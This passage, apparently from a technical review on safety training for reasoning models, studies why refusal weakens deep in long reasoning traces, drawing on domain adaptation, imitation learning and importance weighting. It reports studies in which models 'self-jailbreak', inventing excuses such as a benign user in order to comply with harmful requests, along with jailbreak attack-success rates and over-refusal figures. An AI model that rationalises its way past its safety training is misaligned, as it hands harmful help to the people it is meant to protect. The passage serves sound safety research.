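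| Reasoning effort | Average trace, characters | Safe | Did not recognize harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| high | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from recognizing harm more often, according to an automatic analysis of the traces. The larger GPT-OSS-120B improved similarly. With prompts of 64,000 tokens, 12% of its responses were safe at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high.

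The high-effort traces averaged only about 1,000 tokens, assuming four characters per token, so the results provide little evidence about refusal at a depth of 8,000 tokens. Reasoning also had an unusual advantage on these requests because their purpose was not obvious at first. When a request is openly harmful, reasoning is less useful and may instead lead the model to justify complying.

The effect of reasoning probably depends on what the model has learned to do in its trace. GPT-OSS learned to consult safety policies there, while the distilled DeepSeek models had no documented safety training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models across five safety datasets and found a similar divide. The three safest were reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The distilled DeepSeek models were consistently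 less safe than the models they were built from.

Li and colleagues credit the reasoning mechanism for the high scores, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model in both its fast and slow thinking modes, so much of its advantage may come from its safety training.

### Harmless reasoning training can erode refusal

Reasoning models differ from chat models in training as well as response length. Many were trained on large amounts of harmless mathematics and code after learning to refuse. If this training weakens refusal at every depth, the model will comply with harmful requests more often even at depth 0.

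Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared nine reasoning models with the models they were trained from. On 313 harmful requests, the attack success rate was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. The threshold for success was low: a score of 2 or more on a five-point harmfulness scale. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples.

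Many traces contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, where a model persuades itself to help without the user prompting it to do so. After a request for a plan to steal credit card data, for example, a model might assume the user is a security professional. Such sentences appeared in 20% to 60% of successful attacks. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model had also recognized in its trace that the request was harmful.

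Part of the change was present before the trace began. Yong and Bach measured a compliance signal in the activations at the last token of the prompt and found that it was strongly negative in the original Qwen model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B. The trace then added to the effect. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance signal rose by 3.1 on average and the signal for perceived harm fell by 2.9. Both signals barely changed after a replacement sentence that did not make excuses for the user.

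The study therefore supports both explanations. The shift at the end of the prompt suggests general erosion, and the replacement experiment shows that text within the trace matters too. However, the study provides little evidence about long traces, because Yong and Bach fixed reasoning at 500 tokens in their safety tests.

A small amount of safety data reversed most of the damage. When Yong and Bach added 50 safety reasoning examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples and repeated the training, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Around 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, so it had learned to refuse despite them. The 50 examples came from STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000. Training on more of this data may make models refuse harmless requests too. Fu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model trained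 on STAR-1 refused 36.4% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 1.6%.

### Erosion is not universal, and it may depend on the trace

Zhu and colleagues found a smaller effect that appeared in only some models. After training on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful responses to the HEx-PHI requests tested rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13.3% to 25.3%. Two runs with Qwen2.5-14B did not show the same combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning, and neither did Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, or Qwen2.5-3B trained on a different mathematics dataset.

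To prevent the damage, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. In each layer ℓ, they first computed a safety direction Ŝ_ℓ, which points from the model's average activations on compliant responses to those on refusals. They then measured how far training had moved the activations h_ℓ along this direction:

d_ℓ = ( h_ℓ,tuned − h_ℓ,original ) · Ŝ_ℓ

The new loss penalizes movement either way:

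L = L_reasoning + γ · (1/|M|) · Σ_{ℓ∈M} d_ℓ²

Here M is a chosen set of layers, and γ, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the penalty. The method uses examples of refusal and compliance to find the direction, but trains only on harmless reasoning. It returned both models to about their original level of safety, though their scores on a graduate-level science test fell slightly.

The models did not write a reasoning trace for every request after training, so the researchers could compare responses with and without one.

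| Model | Harmful overall | Responses with a trace | Harmful, with a trace | Harmful, without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0% | 0% | n/a | 10.0% |
| 3B, reasoning training | 20.3% | 46% | 41.7% | 1.9% |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 100% | 10% | n/a |
| 7B, original | 13.3% | 0% | n/a | 13.3% |
| 7B, reasoning training | 25.3% | 60% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 18% | 42% | about 5% (calculated) |

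The table's apparent pattern, that reasoning training damages refusal only inside the trace, may reflect which requests received a trace. The trained models could respond with or without one, and they may have refused the clearest cases immediately and reasoned about the rest. The original models, which never wrote traces, gave harmful responses 10.0% and 13.3% of the time, far more often than the trained models did without a trace. Either the training made traceless responses safer, which seems unlikely, or the requests that received no trace were easier to refuse.

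The smaller model's results with the penalty avoid this problem. That model wrote a trace for every request and was harmful no more often than the original, so writing a trace does not necessarily make a model less safe. The larger model recovered differently. It wrote far fewer traces, and the ones it wrote were harmful about as often as before. The penalty appears to have restored the larger model's refusals without making its reasoning safer.

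Zhu and colleagues also trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt. After reasoning training, the probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy, but their predictions of whether the model would refuse were no longer more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Refusal may have eroded at depth 0, or the decision may have moved into the trace, where a probe at the end of the prompt cannot detect it.

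### How to tell depth and erosion apart

The two explanations predict different things about a model before and after it is trained on harmless reasoning. The table uses invented refusal rates to show the simplest version of each.

| Model | Trace before the answer | If only depth matters | If only erosion matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reasoning training | none | 95% | 95% |
| before reasoning training | 8,000 tokens | 60% | 95% |
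| after reasoning training | none | 95% | 60% |
| after reasoning training | 8,000 tokens | 60% | 60% |

A suitable experiment would test the same model on the same harmful requests in all four cells, with several trace lengths in between. The researchers would have to assign the length at random, because a model left to choose might reason longest about the requests it finds hardest to refuse. They would also need to grade the final answer separately from the trace and include harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

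Existing studies cover only some of these cases. The distilled DeepSeek models refused almost everything on StrongREJECT when they had no reasoning trace, which is evidence against the idea that their refusal eroded at every depth. The compliance signal at the end of the prompt in s1.1-7B suggests that such erosion did occur in that model. Neither study varied training and trace length together.

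Length and content would still be hard to separate, since a longer trace gives the model more chances both to rationalize and to reconsider. To reduce this problem, researchers could compare traces of different lengths that independent graders judge to lean equally towards refusal. If refusal still falls with length in these traces, length itself is a more likely cause.

A second experiment could test the remedy by adding the same number of safety examples to two otherwise identical runs of reasoning training. In one run, the refusals would come immediately after the prompt, and in the other they would come after long traces. If early refusals restored safety at every trace length, erosion would be the better explanation and training on late refusals would be unnecessary. If early refusals restored safety only for short traces, while late refusals also worked for long ones, that would be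 good evidence of a gap in coverage. The 50 examples that Yong and Bach added cannot settle this, because they contained safety reasoning as well as refusals and were not compared with refusals alone.

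## What do domain adaptation bounds guarantee at depths not trained on?

Domain adaptation theory studies when a rule learned on one distribution will also work on another. Its best-known result is an upper bound on the error on the second, or target, distribution. For refusal deep in a reasoning trace, this bound is usually too high to be informative, but its terms help explain what training data from shallow depths leave undetermined. The bound also assumes the target distribution is fixed, but a language model's mistakes change the states it reaches next, a problem that imitation learning theory addresses.

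### The bound has three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved an early version of the bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and refined it into the form below in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions, so we have to simplify refusal. Suppose a rule h looks at a state and decides whether the model should turn to a refusal or carry on. Let ε_S(h) be the share of source states on which h decides wrongly, and ε_T(h) the share of target states. Here the source consists of shallow states and the target of states deep in a reasoning trace. H is the set of rules that training could produce. For every rule h in H,

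ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error ε_S(h) is the easiest term to measure, because ordinary refusal tests on short responses already estimate it.

The divergence d(S, T) compares how often two rules disagree in each distribution:

d(S, T) = 2 · max_{h, h′ ∈ H} | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

Shallow data cannot show whether the model has learned the rule "refuse if the request is harmful" or the rule "refuse if the request is harmful and the response has only just begun", because the two rules agree on every shallow state. On deep states they disagree whenever the request is harmful. If half of the deep states follow harmful requests, the term ½d is at least 0.5.

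The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single rule for both distributions:

λ = min_{h′ ∈ H} [ ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) ]

This term is small if one rule can make the right decision at every depth, and large if the model cannot recognize harm late in a trace or if similar-looking states call for refusal at one depth and help at another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the term as impossible to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues explain that estimating it would take labeled target examples, and a developer with enough of those would not need to adapt a rule from elsewhere.

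The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ.

1. On deep states, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of d, the two rules disagree on deep states at most ½d more often than on shallow ones, so P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½d.
3. On shallow states, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

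Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ. The second step makes the bound loose because it allows for the worst pair of rules in H, even if training would never produce either of them.

### Shallow and deep states are too easy to tell apart

Researchers usually estimate the divergence by training a classifier to guess which distribution each example came from. This takes no labels for the right behavior. If the classifier is wrong on a share err of an equal mix of source and target examples, the estimate of d is 2(1 − 2·err), and the term in the bound is

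½d ≈ 1 − 2·err.

A classifier should very easily separate shallow states from deep ones, since length alone distinguishes a state 20 tokens into a response from one 5,000 tokens in. If its error rate is 1%, the divergence term is 0.98. The table adds a source error of 1% and a λ of 2%, both invented.

| Error of the classifier | Divergence term | Upper limit on deep error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 3% |
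| 45% | 0.10 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 83% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 101% |

An upper limit of 101% guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The bound would guarantee a deep error below 10% only if shallow and deep states were almost indistinguishable, with the classifier mislabeling at least 46.5% of them.

The estimate is also only a lower limit on the divergence, apart from sampling error, because a better classifier would give a larger value. The theorem needs an upper limit, which Ben-David and colleagues note is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers. A low estimate therefore cannot show that a model is safe, although a high one can show that the bound is useless.

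Estimating d from finite samples adds a further correction, which grows with the complexity of H:

4 · √( (2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of unlabeled examples from each distribution, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the rules in H can fit. For the linear classifier in the 2010 paper, which has v = 1,601, the correction is about 0.86 even with a million examples from each distribution and 95% confidence. Language models have billions of parameters, so this kind of guarantee is not achievable for the full network.

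### A loose bound does not show that refusal fails

The bound is an upper limit on error, so the true error can be far lower. In the 2006 paper, for example, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the text.

| Representation | Training loss | Estimated divergence d (maximum 2) | Error on biomedical text |
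|---|---|---|---|
| original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| random combinations of features | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| features matched across the two fields | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a classifier could easily separate financial from biomedical text, and half the estimated divergence was 0.90. Yet the program labeled about three quarters of the words correctly. A model that refuses reliably 5,000 tokens into a trace would be similar, because its reliability would not make the two kinds of state harder to tell apart.

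The second row shows the opposite mistake. Random combinations of features hid the difference between the two fields but also the information needed for the task, so the error more than doubled. The third representation, whose features came from words that behave similarly in both fields, did best because it removed much of the difference between them and kept most of the useful information.

For refusal, the best representation would capture whether the model is heading towards harm and ignore how much it has written. Suppose every rule in H depended only on a score for harm, and the share of states in any range of scores differed by at most 5 percentage points between shallow and deep positions. Then the divergence term would be at most 0.05. With the same source error and λ as before, the upper limit on error at deep positions would fall from 101% to 8%.

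*Any-Depth Alignment* provides some evidence that such features exist, since it found a safety signal in model activations that did not vary with depth. But the bound would apply only if the model's refusals depended on that signal. Training on short refusals does not specifically teach a network to ignore depth, because whenever the network should refuse in its training data, the response has just begun.

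The bound was also useful for comparing sources, even when its value was too high to be informative. In the 2010 experiments on product reviews, the divergence alone was well above 0.5 when book or DVD reviews were the source, so the bound allowed for more error than random guessing would produce. More distant sources still led to higher error on the target reviews. A developer could similarly use divergence to decide which depths to test first.

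### Other assumptions cannot replace these terms

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no training method can avoid the divergence and λ terms in general if it has only labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples. Even under covariate shift, neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough without the other.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical training data. In both, the shallow states have the same labels and the deep states look the same. In one world the right decision on every deep state is to refuse, and in the other it is to carry on. Any rule that is right about a deep state in one world is wrong about it in the other, so its error rates on deep states in the two worlds add up to 1. Every method therefore has an error rate of at least one half on deep states in at least one of the worlds.

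Another example in the paper shows why a small divergence can mislead. Source and target points alternate along a line, so simple threshold rules can barely tell the two groups apart. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point has the label 1. Each point's label is fixed, so this is covariate shift, but a threshold rule that fits the source perfectly is wrong on almost every target point. Refusal could fail this way if two traces contained nearly the same alarming passage but only one had established that the request was innocent.

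These are worst cases, and a real developer knows more than the theorem assumes. Pretraining teaches a model a lot about which requests are harmful, and people can judge what it should do in a deep state. The theorem implies only that the developer has to supply this knowledge as an explicit assumption or as labeled deep examples, and that reweighting the shallow examples cannot replace it.

Labeled deep examples reduce the penalty directly. If training gives them a total weight of α and the shallow examples 1 − α, the 2010 paper shows that the weighted error differs from the deep error by at most

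(1 − α) · (½d + λ).

In the worked example, ½d + λ is 1.00, so giving deep examples 90% of the weight reduces the penalty to 0.10 but increases random error. If only 100 of 10,000 examples are deep, the result then depends mostly on those 100, and the sampling term in the bound is about nine times as large as it would be if every example were weighted equally. A developer therefore needs a reasonable number of deep examples as well as a high weight on them.

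### What Wang and colleagues' use of the bound leaves unproved

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, used an informal version of the bound to explain why refusal training fails on disguised requests. They studied a shift in the prompts, not in depth. They fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1. The small training set had 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless instructions, and the large one had 5,000 and 30,000. GPT-4o wrote the responses.

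The larger dataset helped mainly on the kind of request it contained. Attack success against the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 7.5% to 3.5% on plainly harmful requests, but rose from 57.9% to 61.4% on average across four kinds of disguised request. The average on disguised requests for the 70-billion-parameter model fell only from 76.6% to 69.1%. In the bound's terms, more data of the same kind lowered the source error but left most of the gap between source and target.

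Wang and colleagues then had each model answer every request several times and scored only the best response. In the first round of tests, choosing the best of 128 responses reduced attack success on disguised requests by an average of 60%. They also trained models to reason about safety before answering. The table shows averages across the four kinds of disguised request for models trained on the larger dataset.

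| Model | Training | One response | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | direct refusals | 61.4% | 37.6% | 18.4% |
| 8B | safety reasoning | 16.3% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 70B | direct refusals | 69.1% | 46.3% | 19.8% (best of 128) |
| 70B | safety reasoning | 15.3% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

They conclude that the models already had enough knowledge about safety, and that refusal training failed to draw it out consistently. The first claim goes further than the sampling test supports. A model that refuses a request only 2% of the time will refuse at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time. The test shows that refusal remained possible, but a user normally receives one response. Running the same test on the base models would show how much of the effect comes from refusal training.

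To study divergence, Wang and colleagues plotted activations from the 22nd layer. In models trained on direct refusals, plainly harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but disguised harmful requests were separate from the plain ones and overlapped with harmless ones. In models trained with safety reasoning, almost all harmful requests were separate from harmless ones. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning reduced the divergence term.

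This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the plots do not measure the term in the theorem. They show a few directions of variation in one layer, and the overlap could result from the model's decision to comply rather than cause it. An upper bound on error also does not imply that a large divergence leads to failure. In addition, λ is unmeasured, and equating error with attack success would give a model that refused every request an error of zero.

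Results from two methods that train internal representations directly give the hypothesis some support. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these methods reduced average attack success on the disguised requests from 13.8% to 1.5% and 1.0%, compared with 8.3% for safety reasoning. But the methods differ in more than their effect on divergence, so those other differences could also explain the results.

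On one kind of disguised request, a model trained to reason step by step failed 30.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 31.5% for a model trained to refuse directly. Adding self-criticism reduced failures to 11.0%, but the model sometimes rated its own reasoning trace as completely unsafe and then gave the harmful answer. Requiring it to base the answer on its rating reduced failures to 4.5%. The model therefore also needed training to begin its answer with a refusal when it had rated its trace unsafe.

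### The same refusals worked in one format and barely in another

A more direct test keeps the refusal examples the same and changes only the kind of state in which the model sees them. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, using an artificial text format that preserves the meaning of a request but looks unlike ordinary language. They used harmless tasks to teach Llama3-8B the format, then repeated the training with refusal examples added either in that format or in ordinary language.

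| Refusal examples added | Attack success, ordinary format | Attack success, new format | School mathematics, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| in the ordinary format | 1.7% | 38.3% | 64.0% |
| in the new format | 1.0% | 8.3% | 65.3% |

The model's mathematical ability carried over almost completely to the new format, but its refusals often did not. Adding refusal examples in the ordinary format made no clear difference, since the change of two points is well within the variation between runs. Adding the same examples in the new format removed about four fifths of the failures. A general loss of refusal cannot explain the failures, because the model still refused as before in the ordinary format.

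In a separate test, the model had to restate each request in ordinary language before responding. Attack success in the new format fell from 40.3% to 14.3% without any added refusal examples, because restating the request moved the model back towards states in which it had already learned to refuse.

This is good evidence that refusal can fail to carry over even when ability does, and that examples from the target distribution can fix this. It is weaker evidence about depth, because a long trace in ordinary language probably resembles the original safety data more than an artificial format does, and because the distilled DeepSeek model described earlier still refused about half the time after a trace that had argued for compliance. Comparing early and late refusals, as proposed in the previous section, would be the equivalent test for depth.

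### Small errors can compound over a long trace

All these results treat the target distribution as given, although a model's own mistakes partly determine it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a learner copies an expert, its loss in excess of the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length because of this problem.

Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it remains in states the expert would visit. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and does badly at every later step. A first mistake at step t of T then spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all positions gives an expected number of bad steps of at most

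ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

If the learner recovers after each mistake, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T. The table uses invented numbers to compare no recovery with recovery after 20 tokens, at a rate of one mistake per 10,000 tokens.

| Length of trace | Chance of at least one mistake | Bad tokens, no recovery | Bad tokens, recovery after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
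| 1,000 | 10% | about 50 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 33% | about 700 | 8 |
| 8,000 | 55% | about 2,500 | 16 |

Without recovery, a trace eight times as long contains about 50 times as many bad tokens. Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. They tend to continue whatever they have begun, which makes recovery less likely, but some traces do turn back towards refusal. We can infer little about a long trace from an average error rate per token unless we also know how the model behaves after an error.

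### Training on the learner's own states

The usual remedy is to train the learner on the states it reaches through its own actions. The best-known method is DAgger (dataset aggregation).

1. Train a first model on examples from the expert.
2. Let the model act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the model on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

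In driving, the expert supplies the correct steering for positions the learner drifted into. For refusal, a person or a stronger model would supply the correct continuation for traces written by the model being trained, including traces that had begun to plan something harmful.

DAgger changes which error rate matters. If the final model errs with probability ε on the states it reaches itself, it makes about εT mistakes in a trace of T tokens. The total extra cost is at most

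u · ε · T,

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When recovery is easy, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to length. When a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

Whether refusal fits the favorable case depends on where the mistake occurs. u may be small for a mistake in the trace, because the model can still refuse before the user receives anything. It may be large for a mistake in the final answer, where a later refusal may not undo the harm. The argument for practicing recovery is therefore stronger in the trace than late in the answer, unless the developer also counts harmful content in the trace as a failure.

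The guarantee covers only an average over the states the model normally reaches, so a model trained with DAgger still gets little practice in rare harmful states. If an unusual prompt makes those states common, the model may still fail in most of them, which is a reason to start some training from deliberately flawed traces.

### When imitation does not depend on length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that errors need not compound with length under certain conditions, even for a learner that only copies an expert. The total cost of a trajectory (one complete run) must have a fixed maximum R. The difficulty of learning the expert's behavior must not grow with length, which is plausible when the same parameters produce every token. The learner must also be capable of matching the expert, and must minimize the negative log-probability of the expert's actions, as supervised fine-tuning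 does.

If the expert always chooses the same action in a given state, the learner's expected extra cost is then at most of the order of

R · log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of expert trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The length T does not appear. For an expert that varies its choices, the error may shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

The improvement comes from counting mistakes per trace instead of per token. If the harm of a whole response is between 0 and 1, a trace that departs from the expert adds at most 1 to the total, however early it departs. A learner that departs on 2% of traces therefore adds at most 0.02 to average harm, whether the traces have 100 tokens or 8,000. A low error rate per token is still not enough, since one mistake per 10,000 tokens affects 55% of the 8,000-token traces in the table. Training has to make departures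 rare over the whole trace, and a complete expert trace helps because it provides a training target at every position.

The result is less reassuring about short refusals than it may seem. If the ideal model refuses immediately, a 50-token refusal is a complete trajectory, and learning to copy it is enough for similar prompts. But when the deployed model always reasons for thousands of tokens first, a complete trajectory must include that reasoning, so even ten thousand short refusals add nothing to n.

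## Can importance weighting correct for missing long trajectories?

Importance weighting makes some training examples count more than others, so that averages over the training data match averages over the states the model encounters in use. It can correct for long reasoning traces that are rare in the data, but not for ones that are missing. Even correcting for rare traces is difficult, because weights on whole traces become extremely uneven as the traces get longer. The weights may also lose their effect on deep networks that fit their training data closely.

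### The identity and its condition

Training measures the average loss over source states, while safety depends on the average over target states. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_S(s) turns one average into the other:

E_{s∼p_T}[ℓ(s)] = Σ_s p_T(s) · ℓ(s) = Σ_s p_S(s) · ( p_T(s) / p_S(s) ) · ℓ(s) = E_{s∼p_S}[ w(s) · ℓ(s) ]

The ratio w(s) = p_T(s)/p_S(s) is the importance weight. A state that is three times as common in use as in training has a weight of 3.

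The division requires p_S(s) > 0 for every state with positive target probability and nonzero loss. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) calls a slightly stricter version of this condition absolute continuity: anything with zero probability in training must also have zero probability in use.

The hypothetical dataset of 10,000 short refusals does not meet the condition. Its weighted loss is a sum over the states in the data, and none of those states is at depth 5,000, so no choice of weights can add a loss term for that depth. Reweighting also can't distinguish a model that has learned to refuse at every depth from one that has learned to refuse only at the start of a response, because both have zero loss on every shallow state, whatever the weights.

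The average weight can reveal the gap. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) points out that the weights average exactly 1 when the source covers the target. If we consider only depth, the short refusals cover 50 of 8,000 positions, and each covered position has a weight of (1/8,000)/(1/50) = 0.00625. The average is therefore also 0.00625, the share of the target that the data cover. Many practitioners rescale the weights to add up to 1, which hides the low average.

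A model that samples freely gives every text some probability, so its own responses meet the condition in theory, but this helps little in a finite sample. Suppose harmful plans late in a reasoning trace make up 1% of target examples but only one in a million source examples, and the model fails on all of them. Each such example then has a weight of 10,000. A sample of 10,000 source examples has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the estimated failure rate from these plans is 0%. If it contains one, the estimate is 100%. The estimates average to the correct 1% over many samples, but no single sample gives an accurate estimate.

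### The cost in variance

The mean square of the weights determines how serious this problem is. Because the weights average 1, their variance is E[w²] − 1. For a fixed rule, m examples and weights no larger than M, Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted training error + 2M · log(1/δ) / (3m) + √( 2 · E[w²] · log(1/δ) / m ).

In the last term, doubling the mean square weight E[w²] has the same effect as halving the number of examples m. A lower bound in the same paper depends on E[w²]/m in nearly the same way, so no proof could remove this dependence in general.

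In one of their experiments, the source and target were both mixtures of bell curves. Weighted training learned the task fairly quickly when the source curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the learned rule was wrong on close to half of the test cases, even with 5,000 training examples. A narrow source produces few points in the outer parts of the target, and those few have very large weights.

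The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of examples. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives the usual formula:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If all n weights are equal, the ESS is n, and if one weight is much larger than the rest combined, the ESS is close to 1. For a large sample, the ESS is about n / E[w²].

Importance weighting is harder for long responses because the weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose each token's weight is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Each weight then has a mean of 1 and a mean square of (0.81 + 1.21)/2 = 1.01. Because the weights are independent, their mean squares multiply, so the weight of a T-token response has a mean square of 1.01^T.

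| Tokens | Mean square of the weight | What a million examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | about 370,000 |
| 500 | 145 | about 6,900 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | about 48 |
| 2,000 | about 440 million | 0.002 |

A real sample's ESS can't fall below 1, so the last row means the result would depend on a handful of responses. For the ESS of a sample of 8,000-token traces to be half the number of traces, a typical token's weight would have to stay within about 0.9% of 1.

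Real token weights are not independent, and many are very close to 1 because the next token is nearly certain. Even so, *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) reports that a few responses dominate each update in reinforcement learning for language models, where the source and target are usually two recent versions of the same model. A set of short refusals differs far more from the traces of a deployed reasoning model.

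### Shortcuts and their biases

Developers reduce the variance by replacing the full product with something smaller. The weight of token t alone, r_t, is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the source model, given the same earlier text.

| Weight | Formula | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| whole sequence | r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T | nothing, but the variance is highest |
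| prefix | r₁ · r₂ · … · r_t | nothing, but the variance grows with depth |
| single token | r_t | which states occur |
| length-normalized | (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T)^{1/T} | most of the shift in long responses |
| position | p_T(depth) / p_S(depth) | which texts occur at each depth |

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that the correction for token t needs only the weights up to t, since the later ones average 1. Using only these prefix weights removes just the noise that the later weights add. In the example above, the mean square of the weight at token 100 of a 1,000-token response falls from 21,000 to 2.7. At token 1,000 it doesn't fall, so prefix weights help least at the depths where refusal data are scarce.

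Single-token weights correct the choice of the next token, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* explains that the states where that choice is made still occur as often as they did under the source model. If that model seldom started writing a harmful plan, these weights add no training examples of abandoning one.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows when this shortcut is justified. If each r_t is 1 + δ_t with δ_t very small, the product is approximately 1 + Σδ_t, and the single-token method follows from that sum. The approximation fails when small differences add up. If every δ_t is 0.001, the product over 1,000 tokens is 2.7 and the approximation gives 2. Over 8,000 tokens, the product is about 2,970 and the approximation gives 9.

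*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the remaining error by a multiple of (Σ_t ε_t)², where ε_t is the largest difference between the two models' predictions at position t. If ε_t is the same at every position, the bound grows with the square of the trajectory's length, as does the worst-case error from compounding mistakes in imitation learning.

Length normalization can give the same weight to responses whose true weights are very different. Suppose log r_t averages 0.001 in both a 100-token response and an 8,000-token one. Their true weights are about 1.1 and 2,980, but both receive a normalized weight of about 1.001. *ReSPO* (2026) describes this bias, which leaves long responses with the weakest correction.

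Position weights would be the simplest choice for refusal training, because a developer can count how often each depth occurs. These weights are correct only if the texts at a given depth are alike in training and in use. In the invented dataset, the texts differ even at the same depth, so position weights would emphasize the wrong states.

The way a developer averages the loss already affects how much weight long examples get. Suppose the training set has the 10,000 short refusals plus 100 refusals that each follow an 8,000-token trace, and the loss includes the traces. Averaging over all tokens gives the long examples about 62% of the total weight, while averaging within each example first gives them 1%. Hu and colleagues found that this choice can determine whether training works. In their reinforcement learning runs, averaging over all tokens gave long failures extra influence, and 150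 updates after switching to it, 45.3% of responses hit the length limit.

### How recent reinforcement learning systems limit the weights

Most recent systems keep some form of importance weight but limit its extremes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization and used it for Qwen3. The method clips length-normalized weights, so a response stops affecting the update once its weight moves too far from 1. Zhang and colleagues clip prefix weights but widen the permitted range with depth, since the natural spread of the weights also grows.

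*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces extreme weights smoothly, without normalizing for length. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative in the main comparison.

Hu and colleagues discard a whole response if the model's predictions along it have changed too much on average since the response was written. When only the changed tokens were masked, training was less stable and collapsed after about 1,200 updates, likely because a masked token stays in the context of every later token.

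The importance weights may contribute little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test in which *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*'s learning curves mostly overlapped with and without the weights, which suggests that clipping accounts for most of the method's effect.

These methods work by keeping the source and target close, so they help little when the two are far apart. Clipping would even reduce the influence of rare deep examples. If a harmful state deep in a trace has a weight of 10,000 and the developer caps weights at 10, the state keeps a thousandth of its intended influence. Some capping may still be worthwhile, since Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up learning. But Cortes and colleagues saw only worse results when they capped the largest 1% of weights in their experiment.

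### Weights can fade as a network fits its data

Even correct weights may not change what a deep network ends up learning. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

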